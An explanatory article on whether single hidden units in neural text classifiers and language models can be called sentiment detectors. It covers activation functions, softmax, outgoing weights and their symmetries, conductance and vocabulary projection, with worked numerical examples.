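# Single hidden units as sentiment detectors in text classifiers

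## Text classifiers, hidden units and what "sentiment detector" means

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. In sentiment classification, the classes describe the writer's attitude, for instance whether a film review praises or criticizes the film. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute layers of intermediate numbers between the text and the answer. A hidden unit, or neuron, produces one of these numbers, which is called its activation on that text.

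What each hidden unit responds to is a by-product of training, which adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are good enough. Researchers who look inside a trained network sometimes find a unit whose activation is high on positive reviews and low on negative ones, and they may call it a sentiment detector. The best-known example is the "sentiment unit" that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). Whether the name fits this or any other unit depends on what a detector has to do.

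### From a review to a prediction

Take an invented review of four words, "superb acting, dull plot". The simplest way to turn it into numbers is to count words. If the classifier has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the review becomes a list of 10,000 counts, with a one for each of its four words and zeros everywhere else. (Counting throws away word order, so "dull acting, superb plot" gives the same list.)

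A hidden unit has one incoming weight for each word in the vocabulary. It multiplies each count by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Suppose one unit has weights of +1.5 for "superb", +0.1 for "acting", −0.9 for "dull" and −0.1 for "plot", and a bias of zero. The sum for this review is 0.6. The unit then passes the sum through an activation function, and the choice of function decides which values the unit can take. Three functions matter for sentiment units:

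| Review | Sum | Sigmoid | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb acting" | 1.6 | 0.83 | 1.6 | 0.92 |
| "superb acting, dull plot" | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| "dull plot" | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.76 |

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)) for a sum z, maps every sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a sum of zero to 0.5. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Tanh gives values between −1 and 1 and maps zero to zero. If complaints make a unit's sum negative, a ReLU unit outputs zero for both a mild complaint and a furious one. A tanh unit outputs a negative value for a complaint, and a sigmoid unit outputs a value below 0.5 that gets closer to zero as the sum becomes more negative.

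This makes "the unit fires" less precise than it sounds. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) defines firing as an activation well away from zero. That works for ReLU and tanh units, which output zero when their summed input is zero, but a sigmoid unit outputs 0.5. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) uses a broader definition, counting a unit as activated when its output differs markedly from its typical value, such as when a unit that averages well above zero drops on English text. But the paper acknowledges that the idea is hard to define precisely.

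The classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class by taking a weighted sum of the hidden units' activations. For example, "superb acting, dull plot" might score 0.8 for positive and −0.3 for negative. Scores can be any size and need not sum to 1, so a final step, softmax, converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Here that gives 2.23 and 0.74, which become probabilities of 0.75 for positive and 0.25 for negative. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both would leave them unchanged.

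Many classifiers use word order, which counting discards. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes three recurrent networks trained to classify sentiment. Each processes a sentence one word at a time and updates its hidden units after each word. At the end of the sentence, the hidden units hold a summary of it, which a softmax classifier uses to predict the sentiment. One network is a plain recurrent network with tanh units. The other two are LSTMs, which have gates that control how much of the earlier text carries forward, and one of them processes the sentence in both directions.

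### Two labels or five

Li and colleagues tested their networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Annotators also labelled the phrases within the sentences, 215,154 in all. The five-class version of SST uses the labels very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive, while the two-class version uses only positive and negative. IMDB, the other dataset that recurs in this literature, consists of whole film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.

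Classifying sentiment is harder with five classes than with two. The plain recurrent network of Li and colleagues labelled 85.0% of SST sentences correctly with two classes and 42.9% with five. Their best network, the two-directional LSTM, reached 87.8% and 48.8%. Random guessing would get about 50% and 20%, so the five-class results are better than they look, but both networks still mislabelled more than half the sentences. Much of the added difficulty presumably comes from judging degree, such as telling "positive" from "very positive". A unit that tracked only whether a review is positive or negative could be enough to classify most reviews in the two-class task, but not many of those in the five-class task.

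### Two ways to build the classifier

One way is to train the network end to end on labelled reviews. The tutorial *Interpreting and Visualizing Neural Networks for Text Processing* does this with a very small network, in which word counts feed five sigmoid units. The data are 50,000 film reviews rated from 1 to 10, and the network predicts a rating instead of a set of class scores. The network is small enough that one can list the words with the largest weights into each unit. One unit's list begins with "worst", "awful", "waste" and "horrible" and continues with similar words. Another leans towards milder disappointment, with "sadly" and "mediocre" at the top. A third starts with "johnny depp" and "high hopes" and then includes "downhill". According to the tutorial, the units are hard to label. In its comparison of two reviews of the film *Sleepy Hollow*, the "worst, awful" unit had a higher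 activation on the review rated 1 out of 10 than on the one rated 3 out of 10. This is consistent with a detector of harsh criticism, though it is only one pair of reviews.

The other way starts from a language model, a network already trained to predict the next piece of a text. This training needs no sentiment labels. Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte (roughly the next character). To classify a review, they ran the network over it, took the final values of the units and bounded them between −1 and 1 with tanh. They then fitted a logistic regression to those values, a linear classifier that gives each unit a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes this as taking "a linear combination of these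 units". The method reached 91.8% on two-class SST, 52.9% on five-class SST and 92.88% on IMDB.

A unit that follows sentiment is not very surprising in an end-to-end classifier, because the sentiment labels shaped every unit during training. Finding one in the language model is more surprising, because its units were trained without sentiment labels. In that setting, one can ask whether the added linear classifier relies on the unit, and also whether the language model relies on it when predicting text.

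Recent work mostly concerns transformers, the type of network behind current large language models. In a transformer, "neuron" usually means a unit in one of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which occur in every layer. Most of these units feed into later layers before the output, so their effect on a prediction is harder to determine than in a classifier with one hidden layer.

### What the word "detector" claims

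To call a hidden unit a sentiment detector is to claim three things: the unit responds to sentiment and little else, the classifier uses this response as information about sentiment, and both remain true on new text. People can easily mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for all three.

Selective response is the easiest to measure. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks test sentences by a unit's activation, highest first, and checks how close to the top the sentences with the concept come. The score is Average Precision. For each sentence with the concept, it takes the share of concept sentences among all those ranked at or above it, then averages these shares. If two of four sentences are positive and they rank first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3 and the score is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1. Because the ranking runs from high to low, a unit that marks positive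 sentences by going strongly negative would score poorly even if it did so reliably.

A score like this is only as reliable as the sentences used to compute it. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) divides any interpretation of a neuron into the inputs that researchers show the model and the rule that turns the resulting activations into a statement. Different inputs can lead to a different statement. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a "horse racing" neuron that researchers found to respond to racing in general when they generated new contexts for it.

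A unit could follow sentiment perfectly and still have no effect on the prediction, if its outgoing weights were close to zero. A description of what activates a unit can also differ from a description of how the unit affects the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards the word "John", both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

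The classifier must also use the unit as a signal of sentiment, which rules out some very useful units. The same 2021 survey reports "intensification" neurons, which respond to words that strengthen a sentiment, and counts them as relevant to sentiment classification. Because a word like "very" can intensify praise or blame, a unit that responds to it can help a five-class classifier without indicating whether the review is favourable.

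A network can do well on one source of reviews and less well on another. When Radford and colleagues moved from product reviews to Yelp reviews of local businesses, extra labelled data brought little improvement. Their method reached 95.22% accuracy, just under the 95.64% of a linear classifier based on short word sequences. They suggested that a model trained on product reviews was not very sensitive to things like hospitality and atmosphere. OpenAI also reported that the model struggled more the further a text was from a review. The mix of labels can matter too. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a 50-unit recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews handled positive and negative reviews unevenly. The researchers traced this to data with about three positive reviews for every negative one, and after they balanced the data, test accuracy rose from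 88.6% to 91.91%. These results concern whole classifiers, but they give reason to check a single unit on more than one kind of text before calling it a sentiment detector.

Some authors use "detector" more loosely, for a unit that simply responds to the feature in question. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked out individual neurons and used them to flag harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This kind of test measures how well a neuron sorts text but doesn't show whether the model itself relies on that neuron.

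### Two views and a compromise

On one view, at least some hidden units have individual meanings that can be described briefly, such as sentiment. On the other, a network represents sentiment as a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of many units, and a single unit whose activation tracks sentiment is one part of that combination.

The disagreement is older than language models, and *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) connects it to a debate in neuroscience over whether the brain has cells that each stand for one concept, such as one's grandmother. The second view became the usual one in language-model research. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the general belief before challenging it. The camps overlap somewhat. Curt Tigges is first author of both *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language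 Models* (2023), which describes sentiment as a single direction, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), which argues for studying neurons one at a time.

A compromise is to label only part of a unit's range. The natural part to start with is one pole, meaning the activations of one sign. A neuron in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) shows why. Its highest activations, around +2.7, come on code with minus signs and comparisons and on text about positive and negative polarity. Its lowest, down to −4.53, come on phrases about delay and duration. No sensible single label covers both poles, but each is easy enough to describe. Researchers have often looked at only one pole, and *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) criticises analyses that treat positive values as the sole carrier of signal. Whether a sentiment unit has two poles depends on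 its activation function. A tanh unit might have praise at one pole and complaint at the other, whereas a ReLU unit has no negative pole.

Researchers disagree about how often the compromise works. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related ones. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as "one thing". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

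A label can be narrower still and cover only extreme activations. In a related Qwen model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They still regard some neurons as polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For a sentiment unit, such a label might be "strong praise, when the activation is above 0.8". A lukewarm review would produce a lower activation, and the label would not explain whatever the unit still added to the class scores.

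## How a unit's outgoing weights become class scores

A unit in the last hidden layer affects the prediction only through its outgoing weights, one for each class. The classifier multiplies the unit's activation by each weight and adds the result, the unit's contribution, to the score of that class. With n units, the score of class k is

score(k) = bias(k) + h₁ × w₁(k) + h₂ × w₂(k) + … + hₙ × wₙ(k)

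Here h₁ is the activation of the first unit, w₁(k) is its outgoing weight to class k, and the bias is a constant added to the class's score for every text.

The scores of 0.8 and −0.3 for "superb acting, dull plot" could come from two tanh units and biases of zero. Suppose the first unit has an activation of 0.5 and weights of +1 to the positive class and −1 to the negative class. It contributes 0.5 to the positive score and −0.5 to the negative score. The second unit has an activation of −0.2 and weights of −1.5 and −1, so it contributes 0.3 and 0.2. It raises both scores because its activation and both of its weights are negative.

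### Only differences between weights matter

The second unit favours the positive class by 0.1, the difference between its two contributions. The other 0.2 is added to both classes' scores and has no effect on the probabilities. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) show in *Not Just A Black Box* that if a unit has the same weight w to every class, each exponential in the softmax formula contains the same factor, exp(w × h), which cancels when softmax divides by the total. *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) proves the converse, that adding one constant to every score is the only shift that leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

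Adding the same constant to all of a unit's outgoing weights therefore doesn't change any predictions. In *Nuclear penalized multinomial regression with an application to predicting at bat outcomes*, Powers, Hastie and Tibshirani (2017) use the same kind of model to predict which of nine outcomes follows when a baseball batter faces a pitcher, and they point out that infinitely many sets of weights fit any data equally well. A raw weight of 3 to "very positive" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the unit's other weights.

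One common remedy is to centre the weights by subtracting their average over the classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommend. The other is to choose a reference class and subtract its weight from the rest. Each result is then a contrast between two classes, which *Multinomial Logistic Regression* (2023) describes as easy to interpret. With two classes, a single contrast is enough, so the logistic regression that Radford and colleagues fitted has one weight per unit instead of two.

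A unit in a five-class classifier might have outgoing weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, from very negative to very positive. Their average is 3, so the centred weights are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the unit's effect at an activation of 0.8, assuming that the rest of the classifier adds the same amount to each class's score.

| Class | Raw weight | Centred weight | Centred contribution | Probability |
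|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 1 | −2 | −1.6 | 0.02 |
| Negative | 2 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.05 |
| Neutral | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Positive | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Very positive | 5 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.56 |

The unit multiplies the odds of very positive against very negative (the ratio of their probabilities) by exp(0.8 × (5 − 1)), or e^3.2, which is about 24.5. The centred weights give the same answer, since 2 − (−2) is also 4. All five raw weights are positive, so the unit raises all five scores. But it raises the score of very negative the least, so that class's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.02.

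A small increase in activation raises a class's probability only if the weight to that class exceeds the average weight, where each class counts in proportion to its current probability. At an activation of 0.8, the average centred weight is about 1.28. The "positive" class has a centred weight of 1, so increasing the activation to 1 lowers its probability from 0.25 to 0.23, while the probability of "very positive" rises to 0.64. Comparing classes in pairs avoids this complication, because the unit's effect on the odds between two classes depends only on its activation and the difference between its two weights. The weights need not rise steadily from one end of the scale to the other, and some units have higher weights for both extremes than for the middle.

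### Why the largest weight may not mark the most important unit

A unit's contribution to a class score is its activation times its outgoing weight, so the size of the weight means little without the typical size of the activation. Sorting units by outgoing weight alone is therefore an unreliable way to find a sentiment detector. With ReLU units, the activation can be scaled up and the weight scaled down by the same factor without changing the contribution. For example, a ReLU unit with an activation of 1.6 on "superb acting" and a weight of 2 to the positive class contributes 3.2. If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the activation becomes 16 and the weight 0.2, and the contribution is still 3.2. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) catalogue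 changes of this kind, which alter a network's weights and activations but leave its output the same on every input.

Tanh units do not allow an exact trade, because their activations stay between −1 and 1, but comparing their outgoing weights is still risky. A unit that varies only between −0.05 and 0.05 can change a score by at most 1 with a weight of 10, while a unit that uses the full range can change it by 4 with a weight of 2. A simple correction is to multiply each centred weight by the standard deviation of the unit's activation over a set of reviews, though the result then depends on which reviews are used.

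The sign of a tanh unit's weights is also arbitrary. Because tanh(−z) equals −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, as *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) shows. For example, if "superb" had an incoming weight of 1.5, the flip makes it −1.5. The activation on "superb acting" goes from 0.92 to −0.92, but the outgoing weights also change sign, so each product of activation and outgoing weight stays the same. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) concerns how much one can recover about a tanh network from its outputs. Even under favourable conditions, the outputs determine the weights only up to the order of the units and sign changes like this one. A positive weight to the positive class is therefore not evidence by itself that a unit responds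 to praise, and a reproduction of a sentiment unit can have the opposite polarity.

The sign of a sigmoid unit's contribution depends on what counts as zero. On "dull plot", the sigmoid unit from the earlier example has an activation of 0.27. With a weight of 2 to the positive class, it contributes +0.54, which looks like support for that class, but it would contribute 1 if its summed input were zero. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) describes how to rewrite a sigmoid network as an equivalent tanh network. Here, that means halving the unit's incoming and outgoing weights and adding 1 to the bias of the class. The activation and the contribution both become −0.46, although the total score is the same. Shrikumar and colleagues remove this ambiguity by defining a unit's contribution as its weight times the difference between its activation and a reference value. With a reference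 of 0.5 for the sigmoid unit and 0 for the tanh unit, both versions give −0.46.

Units can also share a contribution to a class score or cancel each other out. According to the catalogue of Theiss and colleagues, one can replace a unit with several copies if their outgoing weights add up to the original. A unit with a weight of 2 to the positive class could become two identical units with weights of 5 and −3. Examined separately, one would seem to support the class strongly and the other to oppose it. If the weights were 5 and −5, the two units together would contribute nothing to the score, even if each tracked sentiment perfectly.

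Trained networks are unlikely to contain many exact copies of a unit, but different units often have correlated activations. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* warns that a weight in a linear model describes a feature's relation to the target when all other features stay constant. So a unit that follows sentiment closely can receive a small weight because another unit supplies most of the same information.

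The method used to fit the classifier partly determines which of the correlated units gets the large weight. Most methods add a penalty that discourages large weights. Suppose two units always have the same activation and the best total weight is 4. A ridge penalty adds up the squared weights, giving 16 if one unit has all the weight and 8 if each has half, so it favours an even split. An L1 penalty, or lasso, adds up the absolute weights, giving 4 either way. When the units differ slightly, the lasso tends to pick one and ignore the rest, according to *Evaluation of Forensic Data Using Logistic Regression-Based Classification Methods*. *When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?* describes the choice as arbitrary and potentially unstable.

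The choice between lasso and ridge may make little difference to accuracy. In a simulation in *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction*, four of the seven predictors had pairwise correlations of 0.8, and the lasso could keep a random subset of those four. Its median C-statistic, the chance that a model ranks a case with the outcome above one without it, was still 0.868, compared with 0.872 for ridge.

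Radford and colleagues, who reported the best-known sentiment unit, fitted their logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The unit's large weight is good evidence that it predicts sentiment well, but weaker evidence that the other 4,095 units lack the same information. The penalty also depends on scale, because a unit whose activation varies more can have the same effect with a smaller weight and so incurs a smaller penalty.

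Finally, a large weight may have little effect because it leads to a class that is never a likely prediction. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) calculates the direct weights from each input token (a word or piece of a word) to each possible next token. The largest weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Because other parts of the model lowered the score of "utions", this weight affected the model's predictions only about a thousandth as much as the most effective weights from "IN". In other cases the largest weights were the useful ones, so weight size is sometimes informative. In a sentiment classifier, a unit's large weight to "very negative" would likewise matter little if the unit was highly active only on reviews that the other units scored as very positive.

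### Incoming words and outgoing weights in a five-unit network

Many descriptions of a hidden unit start with the words that activate it and leave out its outgoing weights. The film-review network in *Interpreting and Visualizing Neural Networks for Text Processing*, a tutorial by Roemmele, is small enough to show both. It computes y = g(xᵀW₁)ᵀW₂, where x is the list of word counts, W₁ holds the incoming weights of the five units, g is the sigmoid and W₂ holds the outgoing weights. The output y is a single rating, so each unit has only one outgoing weight, which doesn't need centring.

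The word list of the "worst, awful" unit suggests a label, but we need the outgoing weight to know how the unit affects the rating. The incoming weight for "worst" is 0.652, so if a review contains "worst" once and no other word that affects the unit, the activation rises from 0.50 to 0.66. With the same word list, an outgoing weight of −3 would lower the rating by about 0.47 points, a weight of +3 would raise it by the same amount, and a weight of zero would leave it unchanged.

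The outgoing weight is probably negative, because the network predicted a rating of 1 out of 10 for the *Sleepy Hollow* review on which this unit was more active. This is a guess, since the tutorial doesn't give outgoing weights. Words with negative incoming weights also affect the rating, because they push a sigmoid unit below 0.5, but the tutorial leaves them out on the grounds that they don't activate the unit.

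The word "worst" feeds all five hidden units, so one unit's incoming and outgoing weights show only one of the five routes by which the word affects the rating. The tutorial therefore computes the derivative of the rating with respect to each word's count. It multiplies the word's incoming weight, the slope of the sigmoid and the outgoing weight for each unit, then adds the five products. In a network trained on whiskey reviews, the derivative was −0.446 for "awful" and +0.317 for "fantastic".

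A unit's effect on the output depends on the rest of the review because the sigmoid's slope changes with its summed input. The slope is 0.25 when the summed input is zero but only 0.07 when it is 2.5. In one whiskey review with a predicted rating of 94 out of 100, the word "complex" had little influence because several other words were already pushing the rating up. When Roemmele cut the review to its first few sentences, "complex" became important. A unit's influence can vary in the same way when there are more layers between it and the output.

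### Gradients and conductance for earlier layers

A unit in an earlier layer has no weight connecting it directly to a class. It affects a class score only through units in later layers, so its effect depends on their states. The nearest equivalent to a direct weight is the gradient of the score with respect to the unit's activation, which is the rate at which the score would change if the activation changed slightly. For a unit in the last hidden layer, this gradient equals the outgoing weight to that class. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates the unit's contribution to the score for a given text.

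The estimate fails when a later part of the network has saturated. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) give a small example in which an input x sets a unit to 2x, and the output equals the unit's activation up to a ceiling of 1. When x is 1, the activation is 2, so a small change in the unit doesn't affect the output and the gradient is zero. Yet without the unit, the output would be 0 instead of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues note a similar problem with silent ReLU units. If a unit is active on a neutral text and silent on a complaint, its silence may cause the lower score, but the gradient passing back through it is zero.

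Dhamdhere and colleagues propose a measure called conductance. It starts from a baseline with no information, such as a text whose word vectors are all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the vectors of the real text. At each small step, one multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to the unit by the change in the unit's activation. The sum of these products is the unit's conductance:

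conductance = sum over steps of (gradient at that step × change in activation)

In the example with the ceiling, the activation rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the path while the gradient is 1, which contributes 1 to the conductance. The gradient is zero over the second half, so the total conductance is 1, the full change in the output. In general, the conductances of all units in a layer add up to the difference between the network's output on the text and its output on the baseline. Where the rest of the network is linear, a unit's conductance is its outgoing weight times its change in activation, which matches the simple contribution formula when activations are measured from the baseline.

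The original method was slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, derived the equivalent step-by-step form given here, which is easier to run. They also centred the results by subtracting each unit's average over the classes, for the same reason one centres outgoing weights. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) used this version on a transformer that ranks texts by relevance to a search query.

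Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on a sentiment classifier. The network has 256 filters, each of which scans a review in windows of three to six words and passes on its strongest response. A layer of ten units separates the filters from the output, so the filters have no direct weights to the classes. For 100 SST sentences, the researchers removed filters one at a time and compared the change in the output with four measures of importance:

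| Measure | Average correlation with the effect of removal |
|---|---|
| Activation alone | 0.19 |
| Average gradient along the path | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.99 |

Activation alone did badly because a ReLU unit's activation is never negative, so it can't show whether the unit supports or opposes a class. The average gradient did worse because it ignores the size and direction of the change in activation. Gradient times activation did best, but the researchers consider its advantage partly artificial, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. They offer no similar caveat for the other two measures, and the table gives good reason not to judge a unit by how active it is.

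The researchers then computed the sign of every filter's conductance on about 4,000 SST sentences. Nearly all the filters had only positive or only negative conductance, which the researchers call a division of labour between filters for positive and for negative sentiment. This fits the idea of sentiment detectors, but part of the pattern may come from the network's design. If a filter's activation can only rise from a baseline near zero, its conductance will tend to have one sign whatever the filter responds to. A filter for the word "boring" and a filter for film titles that happen to get bad reviews could both have consistently negative conductance. The network also relied on a fairly large number of filters for each sentence, unlike an image classifier in the same paper, where five to ten filters out of 5,484 accounted for a typical prediction.

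Some filters seemed to have a more specific function. The researchers chose three with high conductance for the phrase "not good" and looked for other sentences where these filters had high conductance. They found negations and words that weaken a claim, along with some stray errors. Filters chosen the same way for "not bad" were more consistently associated with negation. Like the intensification neurons, such filters can help a classifier without being sentiment detectors.

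Conductance also has limitations. It depends on the baseline, and most points on the path are mixtures of word vectors that correspond to no real text. It must be computed separately for each text, whereas an outgoing weight is the same for all texts. Although the conductances of a whole layer add up correctly, the sum for some of its units may not match the effect of removing just those units. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje found such mismatches when they switched off a tenth of the units in each layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits.

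### Reading a language model neuron through its vocabulary

In a transformer language model, we can compute something like class weights for a neuron in an earlier layer, with tokens as the classes. Each MLP neuron has a list of output weights. The model multiplies them by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that passes through all the layers. At the end, a fixed table called the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the neuron's output weights by this matrix, a step called vocabulary projection, gives one number per token. A neuron whose numbers are high for "great" and low for "terrible" directly favours praise when its activation is positive and criticism when it is negative.

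*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* describes a neuron in Gemma-2-2B-it that responds to words about riding, such as "riding", "bike" and "horseback", but whose output weights suppress riding vocabulary and promote words about parents. Both ends of the projected list matter because a neuron's activation can be negative, which reverses the sign of its contributions. The neuron with opposite poles for polarity and delay promotes words like "negative" and "positive" when its activation is positive, and "wasn't", "until" and "waiting" when its activation is negative.

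The top of the raw list is often unhelpful, though, because a neuron can combine several themes. In the same paper, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva introduce ROTATE, which separates these themes using only the model's weights. It relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are extreme and the rest lie close to the average. They found that neurons known to promote a single concept tend to have projections with high kurtosis. The median such neuron was at the 90th percentile of randomly chosen neurons in one model and the 95th in another.

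ROTATE starts from a neuron's weights and searches for a nearby direction whose projection has higher kurtosis. A second term in the objective penalizes directions too far from the original weights. The result, called a vocabulary channel, usually has a clear theme. The method then hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each set of weights. In a check on 20 neurons, 97.1% of the top tokens in these channels were outside the top 200 of the raw projection.

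To test the channels of a neuron's input weights, the researchers had a language model write texts that fitted each channel's description and texts that did not. A description passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the fitting texts. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of the descriptions passed. Descriptions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into simpler features, passed 33% to 49% of the time. In a smaller test, descriptions based on successive batches of top tokens from the raw projection passed only 10% of the time. So if a neuron's top tokens suggest that it detects sentiment, that is weak evidence of what activates it.

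For output weights, the researchers removed one channel and had the model decode the remaining weights into words. A channel's words became 87% to 90% less frequent when that channel was removed and somewhat more frequent when a different one was removed. This supports the separation into themes, but it tests what the model can decode from the weights, not how removing a channel changes its predictions on ordinary text. An active neuron also adds all of its output channels at once, so its direct effect on the odds of "positive" against "negative" comes from the full projection.

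Vocabulary projection, with or without ROTATE, shows only a neuron's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. An early neuron could therefore carry sentiment to later layers even if its projection looks like noise. The method can also miss neurons that work through parts of the residual stream unrelated to particular words, such as those that adjust the model's confidence.

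## Why one unit can support both strongly positive and strongly negative predictions

The reviews that activate a unit most strongly sometimes include both raves and harsh criticism. This needs explaining because the unit's outgoing weights are fixed after training, so the same weights apply to both groups of reviews. There are at least five possible explanations, and more than one can hold for the same unit. In some cases, the unit pushes the classifier towards opposite predictions on different reviews. In others, it always pushes towards the same prediction, but the rest of the classifier sometimes outweighs it.

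Most of the examples below use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. In a two-class classifier, the log-odds of positive are the positive score minus the negative score. Log-odds of 0, 2 and −2 correspond to probabilities of 0.5, about 0.88 and about 0.12. A unit in the last hidden layer changes the log-odds by its activation times the difference between its two outgoing weights (positive minus negative).

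### Activations of both signs

Suppose a tanh unit has a weight of +1 to the positive class and −1 to the negative class. At an activation of +0.8, it adds 1.6 to the log-odds of positive. At −0.8, it subtracts 1.6. If the rest of the classifier gives even odds, the probability of positive is 0.83 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. A good sentiment detector that uses positive activations for positive sentiment and negative activations for negative sentiment would behave this way, so a unit can support both predictions and still be called a sentiment detector.

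The behaviour is puzzling only if one ignores the sign of the activation, for example by ranking reviews by its size. A histogram of the example unit's signed activations, with one colour for each class, shows two humps, one on each side of zero. The class means differ by 1.6 for the signed activations but are equal for their absolute values.

Signs matter in transformers too. According to *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, modern transformers have largely replaced ReLU with smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU. These functions can output small negative values, down to about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU. Many recent models then multiply this output by a second number, which can have either sign, so the final activation can be strongly negative. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* also describes a small group of early-layer neurons whose negative summed inputs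 help with grammar. Removing only the negative part from these neurons harmed the model's grammar and predictions far more than doing the same to random neurons. Although this result is about grammar, it is a reason to check the negative side of a supposed sentiment unit as well.

### Activations below the average

A ReLU unit has no negative pole, yet it can still support both predictions. Take a unit with a positive-minus-negative weight of 1 and an average activation of 2. When its activation is zero, it contributes nothing to either score. But the rest of the classifier learned its weights alongside a unit that usually adds 2, and may compensate with a bias of −2:

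| Activation | Unit's contribution to the log-odds | Total log-odds | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |

A review with an activation of zero has log-odds of the positive class 2 lower than an average review, which divides the odds by about 7.4. A histogram of raw contributions would hide this because none of them is negative. Measuring contributions relative to the mean activation gives values from −2 to 2.

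A unit's contribution, measured relative to its mean activation, depends on which reviews are used to compute that mean. If the unit averages 3 on positive reviews and 1 on negative ones, its mean is 2 in a balanced dataset but 2.5 when there are three positive reviews for every negative one. An activation of zero is then 2.5 below the mean instead of 2, even though the network is the same. The effect of removing the unit also depends on the method used. On a review where the activation is already zero, setting it to zero has no effect, whereas setting it to the balanced mean of 2 would raise the log-odds by 2.

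An activation of zero is less specific than a high one. If a unit activates strongly only for praise, "detects praise" would be a fair label. Its zeros would not justify the label "detects criticism", because it might output zero for a plain plot summary or a text in a language absent from the network's training data, as well as for a complaint.

### Intensity units

With five classes, a unit can raise the odds of both extremes against neutral at the same activation. Suppose its centred weights, from very negative to very positive, are 1, 0, −2, 0 and 1. An activation of 1 multiplies the odds of very positive against neutral, and of very negative against neutral, by e³, or about 20. The odds between the two extremes stay the same. We can call this an intensity unit because it separates strong opinions from neutral ones but does not distinguish positive from negative.

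The next table shows the probabilities when the intensity unit has an activation of 1. The last two columns add the sentiment unit from the previous section, whose centred weights rise steadily from −2 to 2.

| Class | Intensity unit only | With the sentiment unit at 0.8 | With the sentiment unit at −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Negative | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Neutral | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
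| Positive | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Very positive | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.03 |

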